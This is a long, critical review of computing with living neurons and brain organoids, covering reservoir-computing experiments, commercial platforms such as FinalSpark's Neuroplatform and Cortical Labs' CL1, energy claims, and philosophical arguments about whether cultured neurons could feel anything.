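Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*, tried the method on several hundred cultures of mouse motor neurons. They had modified the cells to fire in response to blue light, which carried the input, and 128 electrodes recorded the output. The task was to tell apart ten patterns, which ranged from one flash to ten, all within 0.9 seconds. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Each culture received 3,600 labelled patterns over an hour, and a program fitted the readout to the firing rates that followed. The team then left the readout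 unchanged and tested it repeatedly for 12 hours.

The cultures best suited to the task, which fired in quick bursts about a second apart with single spikes in between, averaged about 80% accuracy in the early tests. The best samples came close to 95%. After about two hours, accuracy fell sharply in all the cultures. By the fourth hour, the responses to different patterns overlapped so much that the readout could no longer separate them. Since the weights had not changed, the tissue must have changed, but the physiological cause is unclear.

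Kim and colleagues partly corrected this drift with weak, regular flashes of light that steadied the cultures' activity. They report that this improved both accuracy and useful life by about 300% compared with ordinary reservoir computing. They also took the readout from a trained "expert" culture, adjusted it mathematically and applied it to a "student" culture with similar spontaneous activity. This cut the student's training time by 80%, to a few minutes. They call this "knowledge transplant", but the knowledge transferred is a table of numbers stored in a computer, not in the neurons.

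### Brainoware

The best-known organoid reservoir is Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University described in *Nature Electronics* in 2023. They put a single human brain organoid on an array with thousands of electrodes and converted 240 recordings of eight people speaking into patterns of pulses. The readout used logistic regression, a simple method that weights each measurement and picks the most probable answer, to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* gives the average accuracy as 78.0%, with a spread of 5.2 points. If the recordings were divided equally among the speakers, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

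*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a later review, reports that accuracy had started at about 51%. That is already four times chance, and an untrained reservoir with a fitted readout would be enough to produce it. The rise to 78% is more interesting, and Indiana University's announcement, *Bioengineers building the intersection of organoids and AI with 'Brainoware'* (2023), attributes it to unsupervised learning, which means picking up structure in the input without being told the right answers.

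Cai's team tested this explanation by treating some organoids with K252a, a drug that blocks enzymes synapses need to change. Accuracy in these organoids did not improve with training as it did in the others. This is good evidence that the tissue itself changed and that fitting the readout does not explain the whole rise in accuracy.

The result is weaker evidence that the organoids learned anything about the speakers. K252a inhibits many enzymes, so it may have affected the tissue in other ways. Repeated stimulation might also make an organoid's responses stronger or more consistent, which would help a readout with any task. The organoids received no feedback on whether the readout had identified the right speaker. A better test would train organoids on one set of voices and compare their improvement on those voices with their improvement on unfamiliar ones. If the organoids had learned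 about particular voices, they should improve more on the ones used in training.

Brainoware's second task was to predict the Hénon map, a sequence that looks random although a short rule generates it:

v(n+1) = 1 − 1.4 v(n)² + 0.3 v(n−1)

The system reached a regression score of 0.8233, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Talavera and Ulmann note that it needed only four passes through the training data, while a long short-term memory network, an artificial network designed for sequences, needed 50 to do better. They describe this as a cut of more than 90% in training time. But fewer passes don't necessarily mean less time, because a computer can run through a small dataset much faster than an organoid can respond to it. The task is also very easy for the right software. Ordinary linear regression would recover the rule exactly if given the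 value before last and the square of the last value.

### Braille

The University of Bristol's Braille study includes the comparison that shows how much the tissue adds. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) used a robot arm to slide a touch sensor across each of the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid, and measured the amount of activity in each region, how long it lasted, when it peaked and how much it varied. These four features set the number, length, timing and strength of the pulses at the matching electrode.

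The readout counted spikes at each electrode for half a second and passed the counts to a support vector machine, a standard program that learns boundaries between categories. The program identified the letter correctly about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% when it combined the responses of three, compared with 3.85% for guessing.

The researchers then gave the same kind of classifier the stimulation pattern itself, with no organoid involved, and it scored 82%. One organoid therefore lost much of the information it received, while three together brought accuracy back to roughly the level reached without any. The organoids' responses could not contain more information about the letter than the stimulation did, because the stimulation was their only source of information about it. A reservoir can still help by rearranging information into a form that a simple readout can use, as x₂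 did in the example above, but there is little sign of that in the Braille scores.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids are valuable for their resistance to noise. When they corrupted half of the channels in four different ways, the three-organoid system scored 83%, 82%, 72% and 68%, compared with 55%, 67%, 59% and 65% for the stimulation pattern alone. However, they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded to clean pulses, so the tissue never received a corrupted signal. The classifier had three sets of responses to the same letter, so it could lose parts of each and still identify the letter. Sending the signal through three different electronic filters might provide similar protection, but the study did not test this.

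The experiment did not require the organoids to change. The stimulation was open-loop, and Liu and colleagues say their work should be read as a study of encoding and decoding, not as a direct test of learning.

### FinalSpark's Neuroplatform

The Bristol group sent their pulses over the internet to the Neuroplatform, which FinalSpark runs in Vevey, Switzerland, so they never had to handle an organoid. Jordan and colleagues, who work for FinalSpark, describe a system of four electrode arrays with four organoids on each. The organoids are about half a millimetre across and represent the forebrain. Each sits on eight electrodes, at the boundary between humid air and a thin layer of fluid. A pump keeps nutrient fluid moving beneath them, a second system automatically replaces the old fluid, and cameras monitor the system for bubbles, leaks and dying tissue.

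Users control all this with short Python programs. Access was free for research in 2024, when the company had room for only seven outside groups. Press reports that year listed a university subscription price of $500 a month per user.

At first the organoids survived on the electrodes for only a few hours. Improvements, mainly to the fluid system, extended this to 100 days in the best cases. Even so, FinalSpark used more than 1,000 organoids in four years. Older organoids also need more current to fire, possibly because glia grow around the electrodes, so a stimulus that works in the first week may fail later.

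The platform can deliver dopamine, a chemical that brains use in signalling reward. The fluid contains dopamine molecules locked inside a chemical "cage", and a flash of ultraviolet light breaks the cage open. In a demonstration lasting five hours, the system stimulated an organoid 240 times and released dopamine when the response contained more spikes. The number of spikes generally increased. Jordan and colleagues say that a single run cannot show that the reward caused the increase, and they present it only as an example of what the equipment can do. (Whether an organoid could feel a reward is a separate question.)

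In another demonstration, they repeatedly stimulated one electrode 20 times a second for half a second and compared the organoid's spontaneous activity before and after. A simple classifier distinguished the two with 95.5% accuracy. The organoid had evidently changed state, which is necessary for storing information, but they gave it no task to improve at.

### The CL1 and its data centres

FinalSpark keeps its tissue in its own laboratory, whereas Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, also sells the whole apparatus. Its CL1 combines a chip, life support, recording equipment and a computer in one box. The chip holds a flat culture of human neurons, which the company makes from reprogrammed blood cells. According to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*, a unit costs around $35,000 and can keep its neurons alive for up to six months. Customers can also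 run programs on the company's own units through its Cortical Cloud service.

Reports differ on how many neurons a CL1 holds. Tom's Hardware gives 200,000. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* gives about the same number and notes that this is lower than figures from the DishBrain period. But IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million neurons for a rack of 20 units, or 800,000 per unit. Some figures may refer to the cells placed on the chip and others to those that survive, but none of the reports explains the difference.

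The company announced two data centres in March 2026. The Melbourne centre now operates 120 CL1s and has about 20 paying customers, including universities and company research groups that experiment with robotics and games, according to The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore's newest data centre needs to be fed*. Renting a unit costs US$2,200 a month, about half the price of renting a high-end AI chip from a major cloud provider. At that rate, a CL1's neurons would need replacing at least twice before the rental fees equalled its purchase price.

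The Singapore site went live on 16 July 2026 at the National University of Singapore, with the data-centre operator DayOne as the third partner. It has 20 units, which the partners use for their own research and development. They plan to expand to as many as 1,000, subject to regulatory approval and tests of safety and energy efficiency. NUS Medicine, the university's medical school, calls the installation a prototype. Every three days, technicians feed the cells sugar, micronutrients and buffers that control acidity, and a gas mixer supplies carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen.

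These "data centres" are closer to shared laboratories than to places that store and process data for general use. Their customers pay to find out what neurons can do, and the known uses are experimental.

### The organoid intelligence programme

The academic counterpart to these companies is organoid intelligence, a research programme led by Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University. It began with a workshop in February 2022. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* describes the programme's aim as finding out whether organoids can take in information, store it and use it to carry out a task, and how doing so changes the connections inside them. The programme also has a biomedical purpose, because an organoid that learned could be used to study how learning develops and fails.

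The group published its roadmap in 2023. Hollender (2023), in *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells*, quotes its promise of "unprecedented advances in computing speed, processing power, data efficiency, and storage capabilities". The plan has several parts:

- Larger and longer-lived organoids, with more of the cells and genes involved in learning. Hartung told Hollender that existing organoids had about 50,000 cells each and that the programme would need about 10 million.
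- Better connections, including a flexible shell of electrodes that wraps around the organoid like a tiny version of the caps used to record brain waves.
- Machine-learning software to encode inputs and interpret the responses.
- Ethical review built into the research from the start.

The first of these goals depends on getting oxygen and nutrients to the middle of a large organoid. Public funding has been modest. The US National Science Foundation opened a funding scheme for engineering organoid intelligence and made its first awards, of up to about $2 million each, in 2024.

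The programme's clearest result so far is that human organoids have some of the features that learning in animals relies on. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues reported this in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (2025), a paper from Hartung and Smirnova's group with Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs among the co-authors. Drugs that alter signalling changed the expression of immediate early genes, which neurons switch on soon after strong activity. Stimulation could also change the strength of particular connections, in some cases briefly and in others for longer.

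The title's phrase "building blocks" is fair, because the kind of learning animals do requires synapses that can change, but synapses also change in epilepsy and after injury. Alam El Din and colleagues show that organoids have the means to store a trace of past input, but not that those traces can improve performance at a chosen task. The best organoid evidence on this is the pole-balancing experiment from Santa Cruz, which came from outside the programme and showed gains that vanished within an hour. No published organoid comes near 10 million cells with working connections throughout.

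### Counting the energy

Writers on biological computing almost always mention that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Talavera and Ulmann compare this with Frontier, a supercomputer that draws about 24.6 million watts to perform 1.35 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Estimates of the brain's equivalent speed range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so Talavera and Ulmann conclude that a brain is between a thousand and a million times more energy-efficient.

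The thousandfold spread in that conclusion comes from uncertainty about what should count as a calculation in a brain. Comparisons with AI are imprecise in other ways too. Talavera and Ulmann estimate that training the language model GPT-3 took about 1,300 megawatt-hours, while Jordan and colleagues put it at 10,000. More fundamentally, the brain figures describe an adult brain of 86 billion neurons, shaped by evolution and years of experience, and no biological processor resembles one. The brain's 20 watts also exclude the power used by the heart, lungs, gut and kidneys that keep it alive. A resting human body uses roughly 100 watts.

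A CL1 has to do the work of that body by machine. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports the company's figure of about 25 watts per unit, and The Straits Times gives 30 watts with life support included. The neurons account for almost none of it. If each uses as much as the average neuron in a brain, then

20 W ÷ 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.23 billionths of a watt,

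and 200,000 of them need about 47 millionths of a watt. At 30 watts, the box uses more than 600,000 times as much as its cells. Even with 800,000 neurons and the lower figure of 25 watts, the ratio is above 130,000.

In March 2026, The Business Times' *Human brain cells run new data centres in Singapore, Melbourne* reported a claim by Hon Weng Chong, Cortical Labs' chief executive, that each CL1 uses less power than a handheld calculator. A calculator needs well under a watt. The claim is true of the neurons, but the whole unit draws 30 watts, which is typical of a laptop.

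A CL1 draws much less power than a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, which can use up to 700 watts, but that comparison would matter only if the two did similar amounts of work. An H100 performs around a million billion calculations a second, and no comparable measure exists for the CL1. For the tasks neurons have performed, such as hitting a simulated ball or sorting a few patterns, the fair comparison is with a cheap microcontroller that runs on a fraction of a watt. Among chips designed to imitate neurons, IBM's TrueNorth has a million artificial neurons and uses 0.065 watts. These are far simpler than living cells, but they don't need a supply of nutrients.

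Even the 30-watt figure excludes the energy used to grow the neurons in incubators for weeks, make and refrigerate the nutrient fluid, and replace the culture when it dies. The Neuroplatform also needs two incubators, pumps, cameras, an ultraviolet lamp, amplifiers and several computers, and its published description does not give their total power consumption.

Overheads like these might shrink per neuron as the tissue grows. A 30-watt unit that supported 10 million neurons would use 3 millionths of a watt for each, one-fiftieth of the figure for a CL1 with 200,000. That would still be about 13,000 times what the brain uses per neuron. The energy argument therefore concerns possible future devices, and it depends on the same advances in size and survival as the rest of the programme.

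### How far off useful computing is

Sceptics can accept that neurons compute and still object that little of this computation is accessible. The Neuroplatform uses eight electrodes per organoid, so most of the tissue contributes only through its effects on the few cells within range. More electrodes would help, but researchers would still have to work out which signals to send through them.

Tissue is also less convenient than a digital computer. A company can copy a trained artificial network to a million machines in an afternoon, but anything a culture may have learned exists in one dish and is lost when the cells die. Talavera and Ulmann discuss "mortal computing", in which hardware and software are inseparable in this way. Its supporters hope that giving up copying will allow greater efficiency, but customers would need a large gain to justify retraining a processor at least twice a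 year.

Chong concedes that silicon is far better at the fast, precise and repeatable calculations behind language models. He sees a role for neurons where data are scarce and conditions are unpredictable, such as guiding humanoid robots through public places or detecting unusual activity on a computer network. Cortical Labs likewise advertises systems that need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks".

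Learning from little data is the more promising of the two claims, because animals do it well. A team that includes Kagan reported that cultures needed less play to improve at Pong than several deep reinforcement-learning programs did. But such programs are notorious for needing huge amounts of practice, and the cultures improved to only slightly above chance. A few lines of code that move the paddle towards the ball would beat both without any training. No published experiment has shown neurons doing a commercially useful task better than the best ordinary software given the same data.

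The Business Times puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips, and Hartung said in 2023 that anything comparable to a computer would take decades. His programme also has a nearer goal that does not require outperforming silicon chips. Researchers could grow organoids from people with and without autism or Alzheimer's disease, stimulate the organoids in the same way, and compare how their connections change. Living tissue is still inconveniently slow and variable for this work, but no electronic device can replace it.

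## Sentience: responding to a signal and feeling something

As far as the experiments show, tissue can learn or compute without feeling anything. The title of the DishBrain paper says that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience", but Kagan and colleagues meant only that the cultures were "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took this definition from a 2020 paper by Friston, Wiese and Hobson, who had stated that they did not mean subjective experience.

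"Sentience" has three meanings in this debate. The weakest is responsiveness, in which a system's state changes with the signals it receives. A stronger meaning is consciousness, which is having any experience at all. The narrowest meaning, used here, is the capacity for feelings, which are pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Some experiences are neither. For example, people with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, recognise a pinprick as painful but say it doesn't bother them.

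Four examples show how far apart these meanings are.

| System | Responds to signals | Has any experience | Has pleasant or unpleasant experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Reflex in an anaesthetised patient | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Bacterium | Yes, and adapts | No accepted evidence | No accepted evidence |
| Culture playing Pong | Yes, and adapts | Not shown | Not shown |

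A thermostat meets the 2020 definition because it turns on the heating when the room cools. The DishBrain paper's phrase about adaptive internal processes would exclude an ordinary thermostat, but perhaps not one that learns when the household gets up.

The phrase doesn't exclude bacteria. *Escherichia coli* compares the current concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds earlier, and adjusts its receptors to stay sensitive as the level changes. Phenol attracts this species and repels *Salmonella typhimurium*. The two have different receptors, but that alone is no reason to think one enjoys phenol and the other suffers from it.

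A person under anaesthetic can be unconscious and still move when a surgeon cuts their skin. Anaesthetists measure the potency of an anaesthetic gas by the concentration at which half of patients stay still during such a cut, and patients usually lose consciousness well below that concentration. Animal experiments have traced the movement largely to the spinal cord. Patients don't report feeling the cut afterwards, but this doesn't prove they felt nothing, because anaesthetics also block memory.

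In *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) use blindsight to distinguish responding to a signal from experiencing it. People with blindsight can act on visual information while reporting that they see nothing. This is good evidence that the brain can process a signal without any experience of it, but these patients are otherwise awake and conscious. Kagan and colleagues also grant that responding and experiencing would typically occur together. The Pong culture clearly responds, so the disagreement is about whether it could be responding without experience, as seems to happen in a reflex.

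### The dispute over the title

Some neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" as soon as the paper came out in October 2022. Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were "super cool" but that the dishes showed "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The blog post *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022) accepted that the network had learned in a limited sense but denied that it was thinking or feeling anything.

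In March 2023, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter in the same journal, formally challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". The letter's 30 authors are listed alphabetically. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote it, and the other 28 signed it and commented on drafts. Balci and colleagues contrasted the favourable press coverage with a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community", which they considered legitimate.

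The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They denied that they had tried to create a media buzz and called their use of "sentience" "deflationary". They explained that ordinary words such as "surprise" and "belief" have technical meanings in the literature on the free energy principle. They had added a clear definition of sentience after comments on their preprint. They also cited a sentiment analysis in which less than 9% of the response to their work was negative. That figure doesn't answer the complaint, because the reply doesn't separate neuroscientists' responses from everyone else's.

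The reply defends the team's honesty better than its choice of word. The team defined the word in the paper, and Kagan had distinguished sentience from consciousness in print seven months earlier. He told Cosmos, a science magazine, that the team had debated the word at length and thought it "formally quite a correct definition". But people often see a paper's title without its definitions. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, reasoned that if the creators' claim was true on the narrow definition of sentience, DishBrain "could experience pain and pleasure". The word "responsive" would have described the finding without inviting that inference.

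Both sides wanted clearer language. The 2023 reply recommended that papers include glossaries, but a year later Kagan thought glossaries would burden readers, especially non-experts. He and 16 co-authors, including Hartung and Smirnova of the organoid intelligence programme, proposed a shared vocabulary instead. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) describes their plan to use a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Language models would help draft the starting definitions, and a weighted vote would settle any terms the experts still disagreed on.

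Authors would also mark whether they were using a term empirically, for something measurable, as with learning, or in a "nominally qualitative" way, for a subjective perspective, as with phenomenal consciousness. Such a label would have made the DishBrain title less misleading. Inconsistent definitions are a problem outside this field too. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of terms for combinations of organisms and machines, finds that they make studies hard to compare. Researchers can vote on how to use "sentience", but they would still not know whether a culture feels anything.

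### From avoidance to suffering

Even on the weak definition, the experiment may seem to be evidence of suffering. The argument runs as follows:

1. A culture playing Pong avoids random stimulation.
2. What a system avoids is bad for it.
3. What is bad for a system may feel bad to it.
4. So a culture that misses the ball may feel something bad.

Kagan and colleagues state their prediction in terms of avoidance, but "avoid" can describe a result without implying a motive. Sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate is still, because the shaking keeps moving any grain that lies elsewhere. The sand ends up away from the vibration without any aversion to it. Random pulses may affect a culture similarly if, as Kagan and colleagues suggest, the pulses simply disrupt the connections that led to a miss.

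The silent condition also complicates the first premise. If cultures in that condition really did better than those without feedback, they can't have been avoiding unpleasant pulses, because they received none after a miss.

Avoided things are not always harmful: cats avoid the vet, and people avoid injections that would do them good. Avoidance is still a useful sign of harm in animals because natural selection favoured those that kept away from common dangers. No similar process links missing the ball in Pong to the welfare of a culture, which gets the same nutrients whether it wins or loses. Excessive stimulation can kill neurons, so the random pulses could be harmful if they were strong enough, but better scores at Pong are not evidence that they harmed the culture.

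### Harm without pain

The third premise is about the difference between nociception and pain. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, and adds that nobody can infer it from activity in sensory neurons alone. The patient who moves under anaesthetic has nociception but, as far as anyone can tell, no pain. A Pong culture doesn't even have nociception in the ordinary sense, because it has no receptors for tissue damage and its "sensory" electrodes stimulate cortical cells directly.

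The spinal cord can also learn, so learning would not set the culture apart from it. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues reported experiments on rats whose spinal cords they had cut, so that signals from the hind legs could not reach the brain. Some rats received a shock to one hind leg whenever it was extended, and they came to hold the leg up, which reduced the number of shocks. Other rats received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position, and they did not learn to do this. The Pong experiment lacked this kind of matched control, so the evidence for avoidance learning is stronger for the severed cord than for the culture.

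People with completely severed spinal cords report no pain from a pinprick below the injury, even when the leg pulls away. Their reports come from the brain, so they can't rule out a separate feeling in the cord. Few neuroscientists believe in such a feeling, though, and the fact that the leg learned to avoid shocks isn't enough reason to believe in it. Similarly, the culture's ability to learn isn't enough reason to think it feels anything.

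The word "may" makes the third premise hard to deny, but also weak. If "may" means only that nobody can rule out a bad feeling, the premise is true of the bacterium as well as the culture. If it means that there is positive evidence of a bad feeling, the argument needs evidence other than avoidance.

### Reinforcement without pleasure

A system's response to reward does not show that it enjoys the reward. Reinforcement is any process that makes a behaviour more likely because of what followed it, while liking is the pleasure itself. It is natural to assume that one implies the other because they usually occur together in daily life.

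Dopamine is the best-studied case. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired more when a reward was better than expected and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. A simple equation describes the signal:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward received and V is the reward expected. The animal then adds a fraction α of the error δ to its expectation, so the new V is V + αδ. If V starts at 0, each reward is worth 1 and α is 0.5, the expectation rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the error shrinks towards zero. A few lines of software can do the same calculation, and the calculation does not require the error to feel like anything.

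Experiments have separated reinforcement from liking in living animals. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when sugar water reached their mouths. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" a reward but not for "liking" it. Lip-licking is a behaviour too, so it is only indirect evidence of pleasure.

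Human volunteers can describe what they feel. In 1991 Richard Lamb and colleagues had people with a history of opioid use press a lever to get injections. The volunteers worked for a low dose of morphine even though they reported no more effect from it than from a placebo. The dose reinforced their behaviour without giving them any pleasure they could report.

These findings bear on FinalSpark's method of releasing dopamine when an organoid fires more. Dopamine changes how neurons respond and how their synapses adjust, so it could strengthen a pattern of activity in a dish. Even a controlled experiment proving that it did would not show that the organoid enjoyed anything. In rats, the reactions that Berridge calls liking depend on small areas in structures deep in the brain, and the published description of FinalSpark's forebrain organoids includes no claim to reproduce those areas.

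### Prediction error as a feeling

*Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) makes a more developed case that cultured neurons might suffer. It combines the free energy principle, which is the DishBrain team's own framework, with a theory of consciousness from the neuropsychologist Mark Solms. Solms holds that an organism feels unpleasure when it moves away from a "homeostatic settling point", the state its body needs to maintain, and pleasure when it returns. Moving away counts as an increase in uncertainty. If prediction errors in a culture work in the same way, random stimulation might be unpleasant for it.

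The free energy principle doesn't by itself imply that surprise is unpleasant, because surprise in its technical sense need not feel like anything. Software that fits a line to data also reduces prediction error, as do the readout programs used with organoid reservoirs. In people, unpleasantness doesn't closely follow prediction error either. People enjoy jokes because the endings surprise them, and a dental patient who knows exactly when the drill will hurt still feels the pain.

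Solms's answer to the dental case is that the errors that matter are departures from what the body needs, so a need can be unpleasant even when the person expects it. That makes his theory more plausible for animals but harder to apply to Pong, because missing the ball doesn't deprive the culture of nutrients, warmth or oxygen. Neurons do regulate their average firing rate, and the random pulses after a miss might disturb it, but so might the predictable burst after a hit.

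Milford and colleagues recognise that many predictive processes are unconscious and that consciousness probably requires a complex, layered system. They doubt that a million neurons are enough. They then compare the culture with four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a phenomenal self-model, which means that it experiences states as its own.
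- It has preferences that events can frustrate, and the frustration feels bad.
- It can't distance itself from the bad state, which seems undeniably real to it.

They argue for a self-model on the grounds that such models seem to help organisms adapt to changing surroundings, and that the culture adapts. Bacteria also adapt, so this is weak support. For the third condition, they rely on Solms's link between prediction error and unpleasantness, which is the point in dispute. The fourth condition matters only if there is an experience to gain distance from. They are suitably modest in concluding that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering, but that its creators' theoretical commitments don't rule it out.

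### What the Pong scores can show about feeling

How much the DishBrain result should affect anyone's belief that the culture feels can be put in terms of odds. If R is the improvement in rallies, then

odds of feeling after R = odds before × P(R | the culture feels) / P(R | it does not feel).

The result is evidence of feeling only to the extent that it is more likely in a culture that feels than in one that doesn't. The two probabilities are probably close, because changes in synapses could produce the improvement without any feeling. If, for illustration, they were 0.9 with feeling and 0.8 without, someone who began with a 1% belief that the culture could feel should end at about 1.1%. Someone who thinks feeling requires the ability to learn might raise their estimate more, because the experiment would have removed one objection.

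Failing at a task is also poor evidence that a culture feels nothing. A culture could fail at Pong because its neurons happened to grow in the wrong places. Kagan, Duc and colleagues therefore went too far in a 2022 commentary when they described neural organoids as a research model "that does not experience suffering". The same commentary called for better ways to detect consciousness.

More informative behavioural tests are possible. Biologists who study pain in crabs look for trade-offs, such as whether a hermit crab will put up with a stronger electric shock to keep a better shell. The University of Melbourne's *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?* describes a later proposal, involving Kagan, to use simulated environments to investigate morally relevant states in neural systems from single cells to whole brains. An experimenter could try to build a trade-off into such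 an environment, but would have to choose both the reward and the penalty, whereas a crab already needs a shell. The culture's choice between the two might reflect only the relative strength of the pulses.

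## Life as a condition of experience

Several philosophers and scientists think that experience depends on having needs of one's own, such as a hermit crab's need for a shell, and that only living things have such needs. If they are right, no ordinary computer could feel anything, however well it imitated a creature that can.

These theories may claim that life is necessary for experience (nothing lifeless can have any), sufficient for it (everything alive has some), or both. In 1892 the biologist Ernst Haeckel used the name "biopsychism" for the view that all organisms feel. In *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience* (2018), the philosopher Evan Thompson defined it more strongly, as the thesis that all and only living systems are sentient. Someone can accept that only living systems are sentient without accepting that all of them are, or the reverse.

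### The cell that makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s to explain what makes something alive. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. These components must keep regenerating the network through their interactions, and they must also mark it off as distinct from its surroundings.

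A bacterium such as *E. coli* meets both conditions:

1. Its membrane lets in sugar and other nutrients, and stops the large molecules inside from drifting away.
2. Enzymes break down the sugar, which supplies energy and raw material.
3. The cell uses these to build new proteins and fats, including replacements for its own enzymes.
4. Some of the new molecules go into the membrane, which goes on letting in sugar.

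If a bacterium's membrane bursts, its enzymes scatter and the reactions they catalyze stop. Without those reactions, nothing repairs the membrane, and it eventually fails. A car factory has no such loop, because it makes cars and somebody else has to build and repair the factory. The bacterium's molecules change constantly, but it remains the same kind of system as long as the loop continues.

Maturana and Varela thought that anything autopoietic was alive, but later researchers disagreed. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) describes artificial systems whose membrane catalyses the production of more membrane. These systems produce themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, but they have no network of reactions inside and nothing like a metabolism.

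Autopoiesis is not by itself a theory of experience. As Thompson notes, the original writings on it don't mention sentience. Maturana claimed that "living as a process is a process of cognition", but he defined cognition as acting in ways relevant to the system's own maintenance, so a bacterium's swimming towards food counts as cognition by definition.

### Need, adaptivity and precariousness

The philosopher Hans Jonas had already connected metabolism with an inner life in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He argued that an engine exists whether or not fuel is passing through it, while an organism turns food into part of itself and exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings. In a line that the neuroscientist Anil Seth quotes, Jonas wrote that the organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

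Jonas concluded that every organism has a stake in its own continuation, and that even the simplest has some faint inwardness. A torpedo that steers towards its target has neither, because hitting or missing makes no difference to it and the purpose belongs to the people who built it. His evidence for inwardness came partly from our own experience of needing things. That experience is good evidence about people and fairly good evidence about dogs, but much weaker evidence about bacteria, which share our metabolism but lack the organs with which we notice hunger.

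Under the original definition of autopoiesis, a cell either keeps its organisation or loses it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argued that this definition can't explain how conditions could be better or worse for a cell that is still alive. Suppose that a cell holds 10 units of energy, spends 1 unit a minute and falls apart when it has none left. If it can absorb only 0.8 units a minute where it is, it loses 0.2 units a minute and dies after 50 minutes, but in the 49th minute it is still fully autopoietic. A second cell in the same spot responds to its falling reserves by swimming until it absorbs more than it spends. Di Paolo calls this ability adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether it is moving towards or away from the limit beyond which it can't survive, and acts accordingly.

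Di Paolo and Thompson also require precariousness. A system is precarious if its processes would run down without the rest of the network, even in otherwise identical physical surroundings. For example, an enzyme taken out of a cell will eventually break down, and nothing will replace it. Scholars disagree about how new this condition is. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis already entails intrinsic instability, while Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later work in their tradition as an extension of the original framework and perhaps a departure from it.

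Adaptivity and precariousness together produce what Varela called sense-making. For example, sugar is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it. Thompson built on this idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), the main statement of life-mind continuity. He argued that the concepts needed to explain life, such as individuality, agency and value, are also needed to explain minds, and that a mind is a richer version of what a cell already does.

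Life-mind continuity doesn't settle whether cells feel anything. In 2022, Thompson found "a conceptual and inferential gap" between responding differently to what is good or bad for you and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. He thinks the case for biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, is plausible but inconclusive, and he says the same of the case for restricting sentience to animals. He also leaves open whether something that isn't an organism could be sentient.

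### Seth and Godfrey-Smith on living brains

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, can be conscious. This would rule out consciousness in machines that are not alive. He calls the view biological naturalism, a term the philosopher John Searle introduced for a somewhat different view.

Seth's argument begins with predictive processing, a family of theories that, like the free energy principle, treat perception as guessing the causes of sensory input. He suggests that predictions about the body serve mainly to control it. For example, a predicted blood pressure can work as a target that the body acts to meet. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision presents objects laid out in space. On his account, prediction originally served to keep organisms alive.

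Seth then follows this regulation down to single cells. Every neuron has to maintain itself, and some of the spikes that carry its signals may also protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. In his final and most speculative step, he uses the free energy principle to argue that metabolism and perception are in some physical sense the same process, since both reduce a kind of free energy. Thermodynamic free energy measures the capacity to do work, while variational free energy measures how badly a model fits its input. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means.

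The earlier steps make it plausible that nobody could cleanly separate a brain's signalling from its upkeep, but they don't show whether experience depends on the signalling or the upkeep. Similarly, an incandescent bulb can't give light without heating its filament, but light doesn't require a hot filament, since an LED works without one.

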